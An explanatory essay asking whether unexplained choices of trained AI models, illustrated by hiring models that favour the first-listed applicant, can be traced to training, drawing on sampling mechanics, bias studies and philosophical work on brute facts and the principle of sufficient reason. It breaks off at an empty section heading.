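# Whether unexplained decisions of trained AI models can be traced to training or must be accepted as primitive

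## What a trained model's decision is and when it counts as unexplained

A trained AI model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure has set, and only in small part on rules that a programmer wrote. These models write, translate and program, and companies also use them to make judgements, such as when screening job applications. Occasionally a model does something that even its developers cannot explain, such as favouring one of two candidates with the same qualifications or mentioning goblins in answers about something else. Such choices may result from how the model was made, or some of them may be primitive, meaning that they have no further explanation.

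A trained model's decision is an output, or a stable tendency to give that output, when the model could have given a different one. Calling it a decision does not imply that the model deliberated.

### How training produces a model

The program at the core is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters, or weights. Large models have many billions of them. The network's architecture is its fixed layout, which developers choose before training. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism makes some parts of the input count for more than others (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

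The parameters start out as random numbers. During pretraining, the network runs through a vast body of text and predicts at each point what comes next. The optimiser is the rule that uses the errors to adjust the parameters. It usually relies on some form of gradient descent, which computes for each parameter which direction would have reduced the error and moves it slightly that way. After trillions of these adjustments, the result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly.

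Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward or a penalty, and the optimiser makes answers like the rewarded ones more probable. The reward may come from human ratings, or from an automatic check where an answer is clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics.

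The record of a training run also includes its seed and checkpoints. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing only the seed gives different final parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training.

Once training ends, the parameters stay put. Until the developer updates the model, every user's request runs through the same numbers.

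### From probabilities to a choice

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, which both *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) and *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) set out, converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

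T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can usually set. A sampler, a short piece of ordinary code outside the network, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose that only two tokens matter, "First" and "Second", and that the score of "First" is higher by 2.2. At temperature 1 the odds are exp(2.2) to 1, or about 9 to 1, so the sampler draws "First" 90 percent of the time. At temperature 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. At temperature 0.5 they rise to 81 to 1, or almost 99 percent. At temperature 0 the sampler always takes the token with the highest score, which here is "First". The parameters are the same in all four cases, so a figure such as "90 percent" describes a model together with a prompt and a temperature. Output at temperature 0 also does not show how strong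 the preference is, because a score gap of 0.01 would give "First" every time, as a gap of 2.2 does.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) encountered this in *Fragile Preferences* when they asked some small, now superseded models which of two paint colours was better for a child's room. With one pair of colours, GPT-4o-mini chose whichever was listed first in 100 percent of trials at temperature 0 and 89 percent at temperature 1.

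A single draw and a stable tendency therefore need different treatment. If the sampler draws "First" in trial 36 and "Second" in trial 37 from the same prompt, training cannot explain the difference, because both trials use the same parameters and so share the same training history. The difference comes from a random number that the sampler got from outside the network. The 90 percent tendency, however, stays the same from trial to trial and comes from the parameters, so training could explain it.

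At temperature 0 the output is deterministic only in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on his blog an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that servers process requests in batches, the batch size varies with the load, and the results of the arithmetic vary slightly with the batch size. When two scores are almost equal, a slight variation can change which one is higher. Researchers repeat requests to separate a model's tendency from this noise. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, made 20 calls per résumé even at temperature 0. The noise seems too small to explain most of the differences between models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured it at the level of token probabilities, found that it can change the text whenever the temperature is above zero, but attributed differences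 in benchmark scores between models more to their underlying probabilities or the length of their answers.

If a model writes three paragraphs of assessment before it names a candidate, the sampler draws hundreds of tokens first, and an early draw may determine the choice. The model's tendency toward a given choice is then the share of complete answers that end in it.

### A screening model that favours the first name

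Suppose a company gives a model two CVs that its recruiters consider equally good and asks which applicant to interview. The company repeats the request 100 times at temperature 1, listing applicant A first in 50 trials and applicant B first in the other 50. The model picks the applicant listed first in 90 trials, 45 in each order.

A model with no leaning would choose the first-named applicant in 90 or more of the 100 trials with a probability below one in 10^16, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The true rate is probably between 83 and 94 percent. Each applicant wins exactly 50 trials (45 when named first, 5 when named second), so the model leans towards the first position and not towards either person. If A had been named first in every trial, the results could not have distinguished a leaning towards the first position from a leaning towards A.

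Real models behave in much this way, usually less strongly. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between CVs matched by profession, across 70 professions and some 30,000 decisions. They picked the candidate listed first in 63.5 percent of cases. Twenty-one of the models favoured the first position to a statistically significant degree, and the other, a Gemini model, leaned towards the second. The four more recent open-weight models that Roy and colleagues tested all favoured the second position, although one résumé in each pair was deliberately stronger. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it was listed first. The preference can also reverse within a single model. Yin and colleagues found that their three models tended to favour the first option when the options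 were good and a later one when they were poor.

So the task itself does not force a leaning towards the first name, and some models have the opposite leaning. That makes it reasonable to ask what about this model causes its leaning. It also means that any statement of a tendency has to specify the kind of prompt for which it holds.

A positional leaning can hide a preference between two options as well as break ties, as Yin and colleagues show with a stylised calculation. Option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and the first position adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first always wins, so the model looks indifferent between a and b. If random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction is added to the first option's value, b wins 87.5 percent of the trials in which it comes first, but a wins only 62.5 percent of the trials in which it does, which reveals the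 preference for b. In their colour experiments, eight of twelve combinations of model and quality level had a hidden preference of this sort. The invented screening model has none that 100 trials can detect, since its choices split evenly between A and B.

### Four questions in one "why"

The question "Why did the model pick the first-named applicant?" can mean what in the prompt triggered the choice, what computation produced it, what in training led the model to choose this way, or whether any reason supported the choice. People often answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another.

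The order of the CVs triggered the choice, and swapping them usually moves the choice to the other applicant. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, calls this a triggering cause and distinguishes it from a structuring cause, which is whatever made the system such that this trigger has this effect. When moving a mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses the example of a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but the drop starts the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody wired the thermostat that way. Training plays roughly the same role for the screening model as the wiring does for the thermostat. However, an electrician chose the wiring, whereas very likely nobody chose to connect "named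 first" with "interview". The optimiser produced that connection while reducing errors and raising rewards.

The mechanism is the computation inside the trained model that leads from the trigger to the output. Knowing the mechanism is different from knowing the structuring cause. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, makes this point in the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Researchers might find a unit in the network that becomes active when the model is about to produce French, and might even get more French by increasing its activity. They would then know something about how the model works, but not why it came to work that way. Saphra thinks knowing why matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do next.

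Reasons are a separate matter. According to Ludwig, an explanation of a person's action identifies what caused this behaviour rather than some other or none, and shows what counted in favour of it from the agent's point of view. Whether a language model has a point of view is contentious, but we can ask a weaker question without settling that, namely whether anything in the two CVs counts in favour of the first applicant. In the example nothing does, because the recruiters consider the CVs equally good. The company's request for a name is a reason to name somebody, but it supports both applicants equally.

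The choice of the first applicant can have an explanation even if nothing favoured that applicant. A coin lands heads for no reason, but its landing has ordinary causes. When a model has no reason for its choice, we can still ask what mechanism produced the choice and whether it can be traced to training.

### A complete list of steps that does not seem to explain

Anyone who has the model's parameters can write out every calculation that leads from the prompt to the probabilities. For a model with eight billion parameters, this takes roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. Each step is elementary, and the last few lines give 90 percent for the first name and 10 percent for the second. But a recruiter who asked why the model favours the first name would be right to think that this list leaves the question open.

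A trained model's decisions are hard to explain partly because the model is so large. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges writes that the mathematics of the network, the training method and the objective are all known, because somebody had to write them down as code. We mostly don't have this kind of knowledge about what the finished network does in a specific case. Each word of an answer depends on every word of the prompt, the words already written, a small random factor and millions or billions of parameters at once. Gyges suspects that for the most thoroughly optimised systems, no explanation shorter than the system itself may exist. Even then, an explanation would exist, but it would be too large for anyone to take in.

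But even a reader who worked through the whole list would still be missing two things. The recruiter wants a contrastive explanation, which must cite something that made the model favour the first name rather than the second. A model that favoured the second name would have an equally long and complete list, and neither list would show which entries made the difference. Finding those entries requires studying the mechanism. The list also takes the model's eight billion parameters as given and doesn't explain why they have these values rather than others, which depends on training.

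### What it means to trace a choice to training

We trace a tendency to training by naming a part of the training setup that, had it been different, would have changed the behaviour. This part may be a set of examples, a reward, the optimiser, the architecture or the random seed.

Suppose that the screening model's post-training included 2,000 sample comparisons of job applicants, and that the better applicant happened to be listed first in 1,700 of them. This imbalance is a likely cause of the model's preference for the first name. Whether it is the actual cause depends on what would happen if the developer balanced the order in those examples, changed nothing else and trained again. If the new model picks the first name in about 50 of 100 trials, the preference has been traced to the imbalance. If it still picks the first name in 90, the imbalance was not the cause.

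Uninformative answers can easily satisfy the definition. Without any training data, the model would not favour the first name, but it would not be able to read CVs either. Citing "the data" therefore explains why the model can choose at all, but not why it leans towards the first name rather than the second. An informative answer identifies a narrower change that removes the leaning and leaves the ability to compare applicants mostly intact. The definition can also miss real causes. If either of two sets of examples would have produced the leaning alone, changing only one of them makes no difference, so a test has to change both to reveal their effect. A random seed can also satisfy the definition, though it is questionable how much we learn from knowing that a different seed would have given a different model.

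A decision counts as unexplained when nobody can name what made the difference, either in the mechanism or in the training. The word describes the state of our knowledge, and often the cause is just a lack of access. Saphra says in Quanta Magazine that even companies that let researchers look inside a model rarely share checkpoints, and that researchers even more rarely get to examine more than one training run of a large model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the shortage of public information about how developers build their systems among the main gaps in the evidence. Rozado, who had access only to the models' answers, could establish that order triggers the choice, but left open whether the leaning comes from pretraining, post-training or something else. Calling such a decision primitive would be a much stronger claim, because it would mean that an investigator with every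 checkpoint and unlimited retraining would still find nothing that makes the difference.

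## The philosophical arguments about where explanation stops

Philosophers call a fact brute when it has no explanation. They disagree about whether brute facts exist and, if they do, whether anyone could recognise one. Anyone who says that the screening model's preference for the first-named applicant is primitive takes a side in both disputes, because they are claiming that the preference is a brute fact and that we can know it is.

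### Unexplained, unexplainable and brute

*There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts* (Vintiadis, 2018) distinguishes facts whose explanation nobody has found yet, facts whose explanation human minds cannot grasp, and facts that even an all-knowing being could not explain because they have no explanation. Vintiadis follows the philosopher Eric Barnes in calling the last kind ontologically brute, and offers the existence of the universe and the values of the physical constants as possible examples. If a fact has an explanation that we lack, it is only epistemically brute.

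A primitive decision, in the strict sense, would be ontologically brute. Willert's review of the collection *Brute Facts* quotes Elanor Taylor's definition, on which a fact is brute if it cannot be explained and this impossibility does not come from the limits of a particular person or species. A model's choice would therefore not be brute if the only correct account of it were too long for anyone to take in, because the obstacle would be human memory.

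We also have to settle what counts as an explanation. *An Epistemological Challenge to Ontological Bruteness* (2021) points out that someone who asks "why?" may want a cause, a purpose, or a ground, meaning whatever a fact consists in. The chairs in an auditorium stand in rows because somebody put them there (a cause) and so that the audience can see (a purpose). Any of the three is an explanation, so a fact is ontologically brute only if it has no cause, purpose or ground. A hailstorm serves no purpose, but it isn't brute, because it has a cause. The screening model's choice may likewise serve no purpose, and have nothing in its favour, without being brute.

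For some facts, the question "why?" may not arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* describes the view of Shamik Dasgupta, who calls a fact autonomous if it is not the kind of fact that could have a ground. He compares such facts to definitions, which nobody can prove, but which are not defective for that reason, because they are not the kind of thing that people prove. Facts about what a thing essentially is may be similar. Autonomous facts differ from brute facts, for which "why?" is a proper question that has no answer.

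The recruiter can ask why the company's training run produced a screening model with this leaning rather than one without it. That question is about an event, so no definition of the model answers it. It differs from asking why this model has these parameters, which one might dismiss as like asking why triangles have three sides if a model simply is a certain set of parameters.

Barnes and Ludwig Fahrbach disagree about what we would gain by learning that a fact is brute. In *Explaining Brute Facts* (1994), Barnes tests several theories of explanation by what they imply about such facts. He holds that our understanding has a gap only where there is a hidden explanation, so a fact that we know to be brute leaves no gap. He also claims that we can explain a brute fact simply by stating that it is brute. Fahrbach, in *Understanding Brute Facts* (2005), agrees that no gap remains but denies that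 we have explained anything. *Brute Facts, Knowledge, and Senses of Understanding* objects to both views, arguing that people who learn that a fact is brute understand the world better, in the sense that they replace a false belief with knowledge, but still don't understand why the fact holds.

This last view seems right. For AI developers, the gain is that they could stop looking for an explanation if they knew that nothing made the difference between a model that favours the first name and one that doesn't. But a failed search would not give them this knowledge, since a search can also fail because the explanation is hard to find.

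### Going on for ever, in a circle, or to a stop

Every explanation cites something, and we can ask what explains that too. The questions may go on for ever, lead back to something already cited, or stop at a fact that is brute, autonomous or somehow self-explanatory. The problem goes back to the ancient sceptics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of it as the Agrippan trilemma.

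The screening model's final parameters come from the parameters one step earlier and the adjustment the optimiser then made. Those earlier parameters came about in the same way, and so on back through the training run to the random starting parameters, the data and the code. These can be explained too, since a program generated the starting parameters, people wrote the text and developers wrote the code. Further questions about them are outside the subject of machine learning.

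Explaining a model's choice by its training can look circular when the explanation leaves out the order of events. For example, a model might pick the first-named applicant because training rewarded that choice, and training might have rewarded that choice because the model kept making it. With the order included, the explanation is that a slight tendency at step 1,000 was rewarded, which produced a stronger tendency at step 2,000. The slight tendency at step 1,000 still needs explaining.

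Some endless regresses are harmless. If every person had parents and the line of ancestors had no beginning, we could still explain each person's birth. A regress is harmful when each member can have something only by getting it from the next. If Ann can pay only after borrowing from Bob, Bob can lend only after borrowing from Carol, and so on without end, nobody has any money to lend. Philosophers dispute which of these cases explanation resembles. Spinoza accepted an infinite chain of causes in which each link explains the next, but he thought the chain as a whole still needed a reason, which he found in God, a being that exists by its own nature. Hume thought that once each member of a collection has an explanation, there is nothing left to explain.

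The dispute about where explanation stops matters little for a single step in the chain. If a recruiter learns that balancing the order of applicants in the training examples stops a model from favoring applicants by their position, the recruiter has learned what made the difference. That is an explanation even if nobody knows how the examples became unbalanced.

### The principle of sufficient reason

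According to the principle of sufficient reason, every fact has a sufficient reason why it is so, which means there are no brute facts. Leibniz, who named the principle, added that we cannot know most of these reasons, so even on his view some facts may never be explained. Some philosophers restrict the principle to certain kinds of facts, such as what exists or what happens. Others treat it as a rule of inquiry, under which people should keep looking for an explanation even when a fact seems to have none.

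The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports three arguments that Leibniz gave for the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has a reason. The first is that a thing exists as soon as all its necessary conditions hold, so those conditions together are its sufficient reason. This assumes that the necessary conditions are always enough, which an opponent denies. If some events are truly random, they may not happen even when everything they require is in place. The second argument relies on Leibniz's theory of truth, in which the concept of Caesar contains his crossing of the Rubicon. Few people who doubt the principle would accept that theory. The third argument is inductive. We know the reasons for many facts, and we know of no fact that lacks one. But it is hard to see how anyone could learn that a fact lacks a reason, so we would expect to know of no such facts even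 if they exist.

Leibniz also applied the principle to choices between equals. If two blades of grass were exactly alike, God would have had no reason to put one here and the other there rather than the reverse. As God does nothing without a reason, Leibniz concluded that no two blades are exactly alike. The screening model favours one of two equal applicants, so by similar reasoning the options must differ in some way. They do, since even two CVs with identical wording stand at different places in the prompt. However, the principle only implies that there is a difference. The company had to run an experiment, in which it swapped the CVs, to show that the difference was position.

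Michael Della Rocca's *PSR* (2010) defends the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation. It starts from arguments that something does not happen because it would be inexplicable if it did. Archimedes, for example, held that equal weights at equal distances balance, and a natural reason for this is that nothing favours either side. Della Rocca observes that most of us accept such arguments in some cases. He argues that accepting them about the existence of things commits us to the principle, so anyone who resists that step must explain why some arguments of this form are good and others bad. Drawing the distinction arbitrarily would assume that the principle is false, because the distinction would itself be a fact without an explanation.

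I do not think this forces the conclusion, and the doubt concerns the balance.

We may trust Archimedes because we know a great deal about levers, without assuming that every fact has an explanation. If so, we don't have to defend a line where explanation stops, since cases differ only in whether we have evidence.

*Philosophy needs the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Pruss, 2008) defends the principle by showing what we would lose without it, using moral theory as an example. Most people think it acceptable to redirect a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to shoot one person to save five. Philosophers look for the morally relevant difference, but Pruss says that if brute facts were possible, we could simply reply that there is none. *Skepticism and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (Koons and Pruss, 2020) extends the worry to all empirical knowledge, arguing that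 unless we can know a version of the principle without relying on experience, we cannot rule out that our experiences have no cause. The same problem applies to experiments on AI models, because if a leaning could vanish for no reason, its disappearance after a change in the training data would be poor evidence that the data had caused it.

An anonymous commenter on Pruss's post proposed a weaker principle, that we should look for an explanation unless we have good reason to think none can be found. Pruss asked whether a long, unsuccessful search would be such a reason. The commenter thought it would be a good reason but not a decisive one. Pruss replied that this could lead to defeatism, and asked what would justify even a presumption that explanations exist. For software, that presumption is fairly well justified, because engineers know how computers carry out programs and routinely find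 the causes of surprising output. An investigator of the screening model can rely on that record without believing that everything has an explanation.

### Van Inwagen's argument

The best-known argument against the principle comes from Peter van Inwagen, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). A truth is contingent if it could have been false. Let P be the conjunction of all contingent truths, which is a single enormous statement that joins them with "and". The argument then runs as follows:

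1. P is contingent, because it would have been false if any of its parts had been false.
2. If the principle of sufficient reason holds, some truth S is the sufficient reason for P.
3. S is either necessary or contingent.
4. S cannot be necessary. A sufficient reason entails what it explains, and whatever a necessary truth entails is necessary too. P would then be necessary, which contradicts step 1.
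5. S cannot be contingent. It would then be a part of P, and whatever explains a conjunction explains each part, so S would explain itself. No contingent truth does that.
6. So P has no sufficient reason, and the principle is false.

Defenders of the principle have questioned nearly every step. Some doubt that P exists, because any collection of truths seems to give rise to further truths about that collection, so there may be no complete collection to join together. Spinoza, on a common reading, would say that there are no contingent truths, because everything that happens had to happen. This view is consistent, but it means that no training run could have gone differently, which most people find hard to believe.

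Pruss denies the claim in step 4 that a sufficient reason must entail what it explains. Smoking can explain a case of lung cancer even though many smokers never get it, so perhaps a necessary truth can explain a contingent one without making it necessary. But then a "sufficient" reason may no longer determine what happens. Step 5 is also open to doubt. Perhaps some contingent truths, such as truths about free choices, do explain themselves. Or perhaps each part of P is explained by other parts, without end, and no single S is needed.

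Dasgupta restates the principle so that only facts apt to have grounds must have them. *An Epistemological Challenge to Ontological Bruteness* notes Kris McDaniel's reply that a similar argument defeats this version too. So the debate remains open, and each way of saving the principle gives up something its defenders might have wanted to keep.

But even if van Inwagen is right, his argument shows only that P as a whole has no sufficient reason. Every part of P could still be explained by other parts. The argument therefore does not establish that any ordinary event lacks an explanation, let alone that a particular model's preference for a particular applicant does.

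### Grounds for calling a particular fact brute

*An Epistemological Challenge to Ontological Bruteness* grants that the principle of sufficient reason is false but argues that it is never reasonable to believe that a particular unexplained fact is brute. People have explained a great many puzzling facts, so we should begin by expecting that an explanation exists and that we can find it. Long failure to find one may be evidence that we can't, but it isn't evidence that no explanation exists, because we would fail in the same way if there were one beyond our reach.

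This reasoning has a gap. If failure fits both possibilities equally well, it gives us no reason to prefer a hidden explanation to none, and we should perhaps suspend judgement. The paper also rejects Taylor's proposal too quickly, though Willert finds it the most convincing in the collection. Taylor thinks that we can support a claim of bruteness only through a well-confirmed theory that implies it. The paper replies that such a theory could only stipulate that the fact is brute or rely on grounds the paper has already rejected: that nobody knows an explanation, that many attempts have failed, that the fact lies outside human inquiry, or that a fact of its kind could not have an explanation. Quantum mechanics seems to be a counterexample. On the usual reading, it gives the probability that an atom will decay in the next minute, and nothing settles whether it does. This reading is contested,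 but physicists don't simply stipulate it. Their reasons include the theory's success and experiments that exclude many kinds of hidden cause, which are not among the rejected grounds.

Taylor's test gives a clear result for trained models. No well-confirmed theory implies that a model's leaning has no explanation, and what we know about computers suggests that it has one.

There is also a historical reason for caution about accepting facts as brute. *Brute Facts about Emergence* (Symons, 2018) describes how the British emergentists of the early twentieth century accepted brute facts about chemistry because they thought its laws could not be derived from physics. C. D. Broad published his main statement of the view in 1925. Two years later, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain the bond between two hydrogen atoms.

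Vintiadis argues that emergent brute facts are coherent. On her account, a property may depend on a physical base even though nobody could derive it from that base, because an additional fundamental law connects the two, and that law is the brute fact. Whatever its merits for consciousness, her main example, this idea does not fit the screening model's choices. The connection between the parameters and the probabilities is arithmetic, and a computer can check each step, so there is no place for an additional law.

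### Why this rather than that

A cause of the model's answer may not explain the part of it that puzzles us. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), holds that a why-question involves a fact, a set of alternatives to it, and a standard for which factors are relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" needs a different answer depending on whether we want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate the apple, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away.

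The same is true of the screening model. It named the first applicant rather than nobody because the prompt required a name, and the first rather than the second because of their order. To explain why it names the first applicant in 90 trials out of 100 rather than in 50, we have to look at the parameters and how training produced them. Van Fraassen adds that a why-question may not arise if no relevant factor favours the fact over its alternatives. The right response is then to reject the question, and the lack of an answer doesn't mean that anyone is missing knowledge.

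Peter Lipton argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we need to cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the case of the second. His example is paresis, a late effect of syphilis on the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them don't. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis. But if Doe also had syphilis and did not develop paresis, syphilis does not explain why Jones developed it rather than Doe. A cause can therefore explain one contrast but not another, even when it does not make the outcome likely.

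For the screening model, position meets Lipton's condition, because one applicant comes first and the other does not. Comparing two models is harder. If one model favours the first name and another the second, they probably differ in their data, architecture, optimiser and seed. Any of these differences might be the relevant one, so an investigator has to vary them separately to find out.

### Whether a chance outcome has an explanation

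If an outcome really is a matter of chance, the same conditions could have led to a different one. Carl Hempel thought, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), that we can explain such an outcome only if it was highly probable. On his account, penicillin explains a patient's recovery from an infection because most patients who take it recover.

Wesley Salmon held that an explanation must identify the factors that change an event's probability, but need not make the event likely. Syphilis explains paresis because it raises the probability of paresis from zero, even though that probability remains low. Peter Railton, in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), uses the example of a uranium-238 nucleus, which has about a 3 in 10^16 chance of decaying in a given minute. Physics lets us derive this chance from the structure of the nucleus, and we then add that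 the decay occurred. Railton regards this as a full explanation because, beyond the mechanism, the chance and the decay itself, there was nothing further to know.

One objection is that the account fits both outcomes equally well, because the nucleus would have had the same structure and the same chance of decaying even if it had not decayed. Salmon accepted this and thought that the same circumstances can explain either outcome. David Lewis's intermediate position seems the most plausible. He thought that we can explain why a chance event happened by describing its causes, but not why it happened rather than not, since nothing in its history made that difference.

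In the two trials, the sampler draws "First" and then "Second" from the same prompt. For Hempel, the 90 percent probability of "First" might explain the first draw, but nothing would explain the second. Salmon and Railton would treat the two draws alike. The dispute hardly arises in practice, because ordinary sampling is not random in the physicist's sense. A simple sampler takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs "First" if it is below 0.9. If the number was 0.35 in one trial and 0.95 in the next, that difference explains why the outputs differ. A program usually computes the number from earlier numbers by a fixed rule, so the number has a cause too.

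If the sampler instead took its numbers from a quantum device, then on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing would explain why the number was 0.35 rather than 0.95. The model's probabilities would still partly explain the result, because they made "First" more likely. The result would resemble the "moderately brute" facts described in *Brutalist fundamentalism* (Giannotti, 2022), which have only partial grounds. This is probably the best case for something primitive in a model's output. But the primitive element would lie in the device, not in the trained model, and it would affect single draws without explaining the 90 percent tendency.

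### Picking without a reason

A shopper in front of a shelf of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this "picking" in *Picking and Choosing* (1977), and reserve "choosing" for selecting an option because of a preference for it. In a picking situation, the person is indifferent between the options, cannot take them all, and would rather have any one of them than none.

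Some philosophers have doubted that picking is possible. In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two equal piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser reply that people pick all the time. A person may have a reason to take a can but no reason to take a particular one, and still take one. They compare the person at that point to a device that selects at random.

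The act still had a cause. The shopper's hand went to the left-hand can because of where she was standing, an old habit, or the state of her nervous system. These causes may even explain why she took that can rather than the right-hand one, but none of them is a reason to prefer it. Someone who says there was "no reason" for a choice may mean only that nothing favoured it over the alternatives, and the listener may wrongly conclude that it had no cause.

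The screening model's choice resembles picking, with two qualifications. It is unclear whether a language model can be indifferent the way a shopper can, and the model's choice is far from random, since it names the first applicant in 90 percent of the trials. A selection can therefore follow a strong pattern without having a reason behind it, and an investigator can try to trace that pattern. The pattern also matters to the applicants, because if the company always lists them alphabetically, people whose names come early will get most of the interviews.

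### Weaker senses of "primitive"

Every choice of a trained model seems to have a full causal explanation, and to be primitive only in some weaker sense, mainly because of how computers work. The parameters, the prompt and the random numbers together fix the output, apart from small variations in the arithmetic that have their own causes in the servers. A deterministic program can give different outputs only if its inputs differ. So whenever two cases end differently, they must differ in the parameters, the prompt, the random numbers or the state of the hardware. The same reasoning applies to the training run that produced the parameters.

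One objection is that the causes behind a training run go back to the beginning of the universe and may end there in a brute fact. If so, the same fact lies behind every other event, so it doesn't explain why one model favours the first name, just as it wouldn't explain why one bridge collapsed while its neighbour stood. The quantum device is a real exception, but only for single draws. A more serious limitation is that the argument shows only that some difference exists between two training runs, which may differ in billions of numbers, and not that the difference is useful as an explanation. The claim about causes still holds, as far as anyone knows, but a complete causal history may be a poor explanation. People might still mean one of three weaker things by calling a choice primitive.

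People who call a decision primitive might mean that no reason favours it. The screening model's choice is primitive in this sense, because the recruiters consider the applicants equal. But their judgement is about the applicants, so it isn't evidence of whether training produced the model's leaning.

Someone who calls a decision primitive might mean that whatever made the difference in this case makes no similar difference in others. If a model scores two CVs almost equally, deleting a comma could reverse its choice. But if deleting a comma in other pairs helps the first applicant as often as the second, or has no effect, we have learned nothing we could use for the next pair. The choice has a contrastive explanation, the comma, and is primitive only in the sense that this explanation does not generalise. A random seed may turn out to make this kind of difference. The trigger for the screening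 model's preference for the first position is not primitive in this sense, because swapping the CVs has the same effect across many trials. We cannot tell from these trials whether the preference's cause in training also generalises.

Finally, they might mean that no account of the choice is shorter than the computation, as Gyges suspects of the most thoroughly optimised systems. Whether this is true depends on what we want to explain. We can describe the leaning briefly by saying that the model names whoever comes first about nine times in ten. The mechanism behind it might be too complicated to summarise, but if balancing the order of 2,000 training examples would have removed the leaning, we can still state its cause in training in one sentence.

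## Whether a training history explains what a trained model does

Suppose the company learns that unbalanced training examples made its screening model favour the first-named applicant. The recruiter would then know where the preference came from, but not what happens inside the model when it compares two CVs. Researchers disagree about which kind of knowledge amounts to understanding a model. Some think nobody can properly understand a finished model without studying its training, while others think its design and training are all we can hope to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computation inside trained networks, expect to find the explanation in that computation. There may also be no explanation short enough for people to follow.

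### The prinia's eggs

Naomi Saphra thinks people who look only at finished models tend to tell just-so stories, which are plausible but untested accounts of what a feature is for. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she compares them to naturalists before Darwin, who had to explain animals without knowing how they had evolved.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* illustrates the danger with the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird. Each prinia lays eggs with its own swirls, speckles and colours. European scientists, who had only looked at the eggs, took the markings for camouflage, but camouflage doesn't explain why each bird's pattern is different. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that the pattern works as a watermark, which helps a prinia tell its own eggs from those that the cuckoo finch lays in its nest.

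Biologists later found several kinds of evidence for Swynnerton's idea. The species that brood parasites prefer as hosts lay eggs with more individual markings than those of other nesting birds. Egg patterns are also more elaborate in Africa and Australia, where brood parasites have a longer history than in Europe, though this comparison is weakened by the many other differences between continents. The best evidence comes from host species that spread to islands without brood parasites, where their eggs lost their intricate markings over generations.

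In the comparison with AI, the egg is the finished model, its markings are a pattern researchers find inside it, and the parasites are the pressures of training. But the parable supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to, because the finding about preferred hosts comes only from living birds and requires no knowledge of their history. Researchers could also test the watermark idea by putting foreign eggs into nests. The problem with the camouflage story was that nobody had tested it, and researchers can test finished models too.

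Saphra's better argument is that even tests on a finished model can mislead. A structure may have helped early in training and then become vestigial, like the human tailbone. If other parts of the network have adapted to it, removing it will still do damage, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model relies on it. A researcher may also wrongly judge a structure unimportant because removing it does no harm to the finished model, even though the model could not have reached its final state without it.

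In her interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra describes neurons in image-classifying networks that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. The networks did not need these neurons, and performed better when researchers prevented them from forming during training. In a language model, by contrast, Saphra and her colleagues found that suppressing an internal grammatical structure throughout training left the model persistently poor at grammar.

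An obvious objection is that a model's output depends only on its present parameters, the prompt and the sampler's random numbers. If two training runs ended with the same parameters, the two models would behave alike, however different their histories. So someone who knew the parameters perfectly would not need the history to say what the model does. Saphra concedes that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain neuron becomes active when the input has a certain property. She also accepts that watching a training run without intervening in it cannot establish causes.

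The reply is that nobody has such perfect knowledge, so a model's training history is useful evidence about what it does now, and that some questions are about the past anyway. When Saphra's co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds, the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new text differently. One cluster might have contained only slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. The group could not rule this out from the finished models, so they examined earlier checkpoints and confirmed that runs could become trapped in a cluster, although some moved to a better one.

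A model's training history is therefore necessary for explaining how the model came to have its tendencies, and it often helps in finding out how the model works now. But Saphra's arguments do not show that every explanation of a model's behaviour has to include that history.

### A short program with a long result

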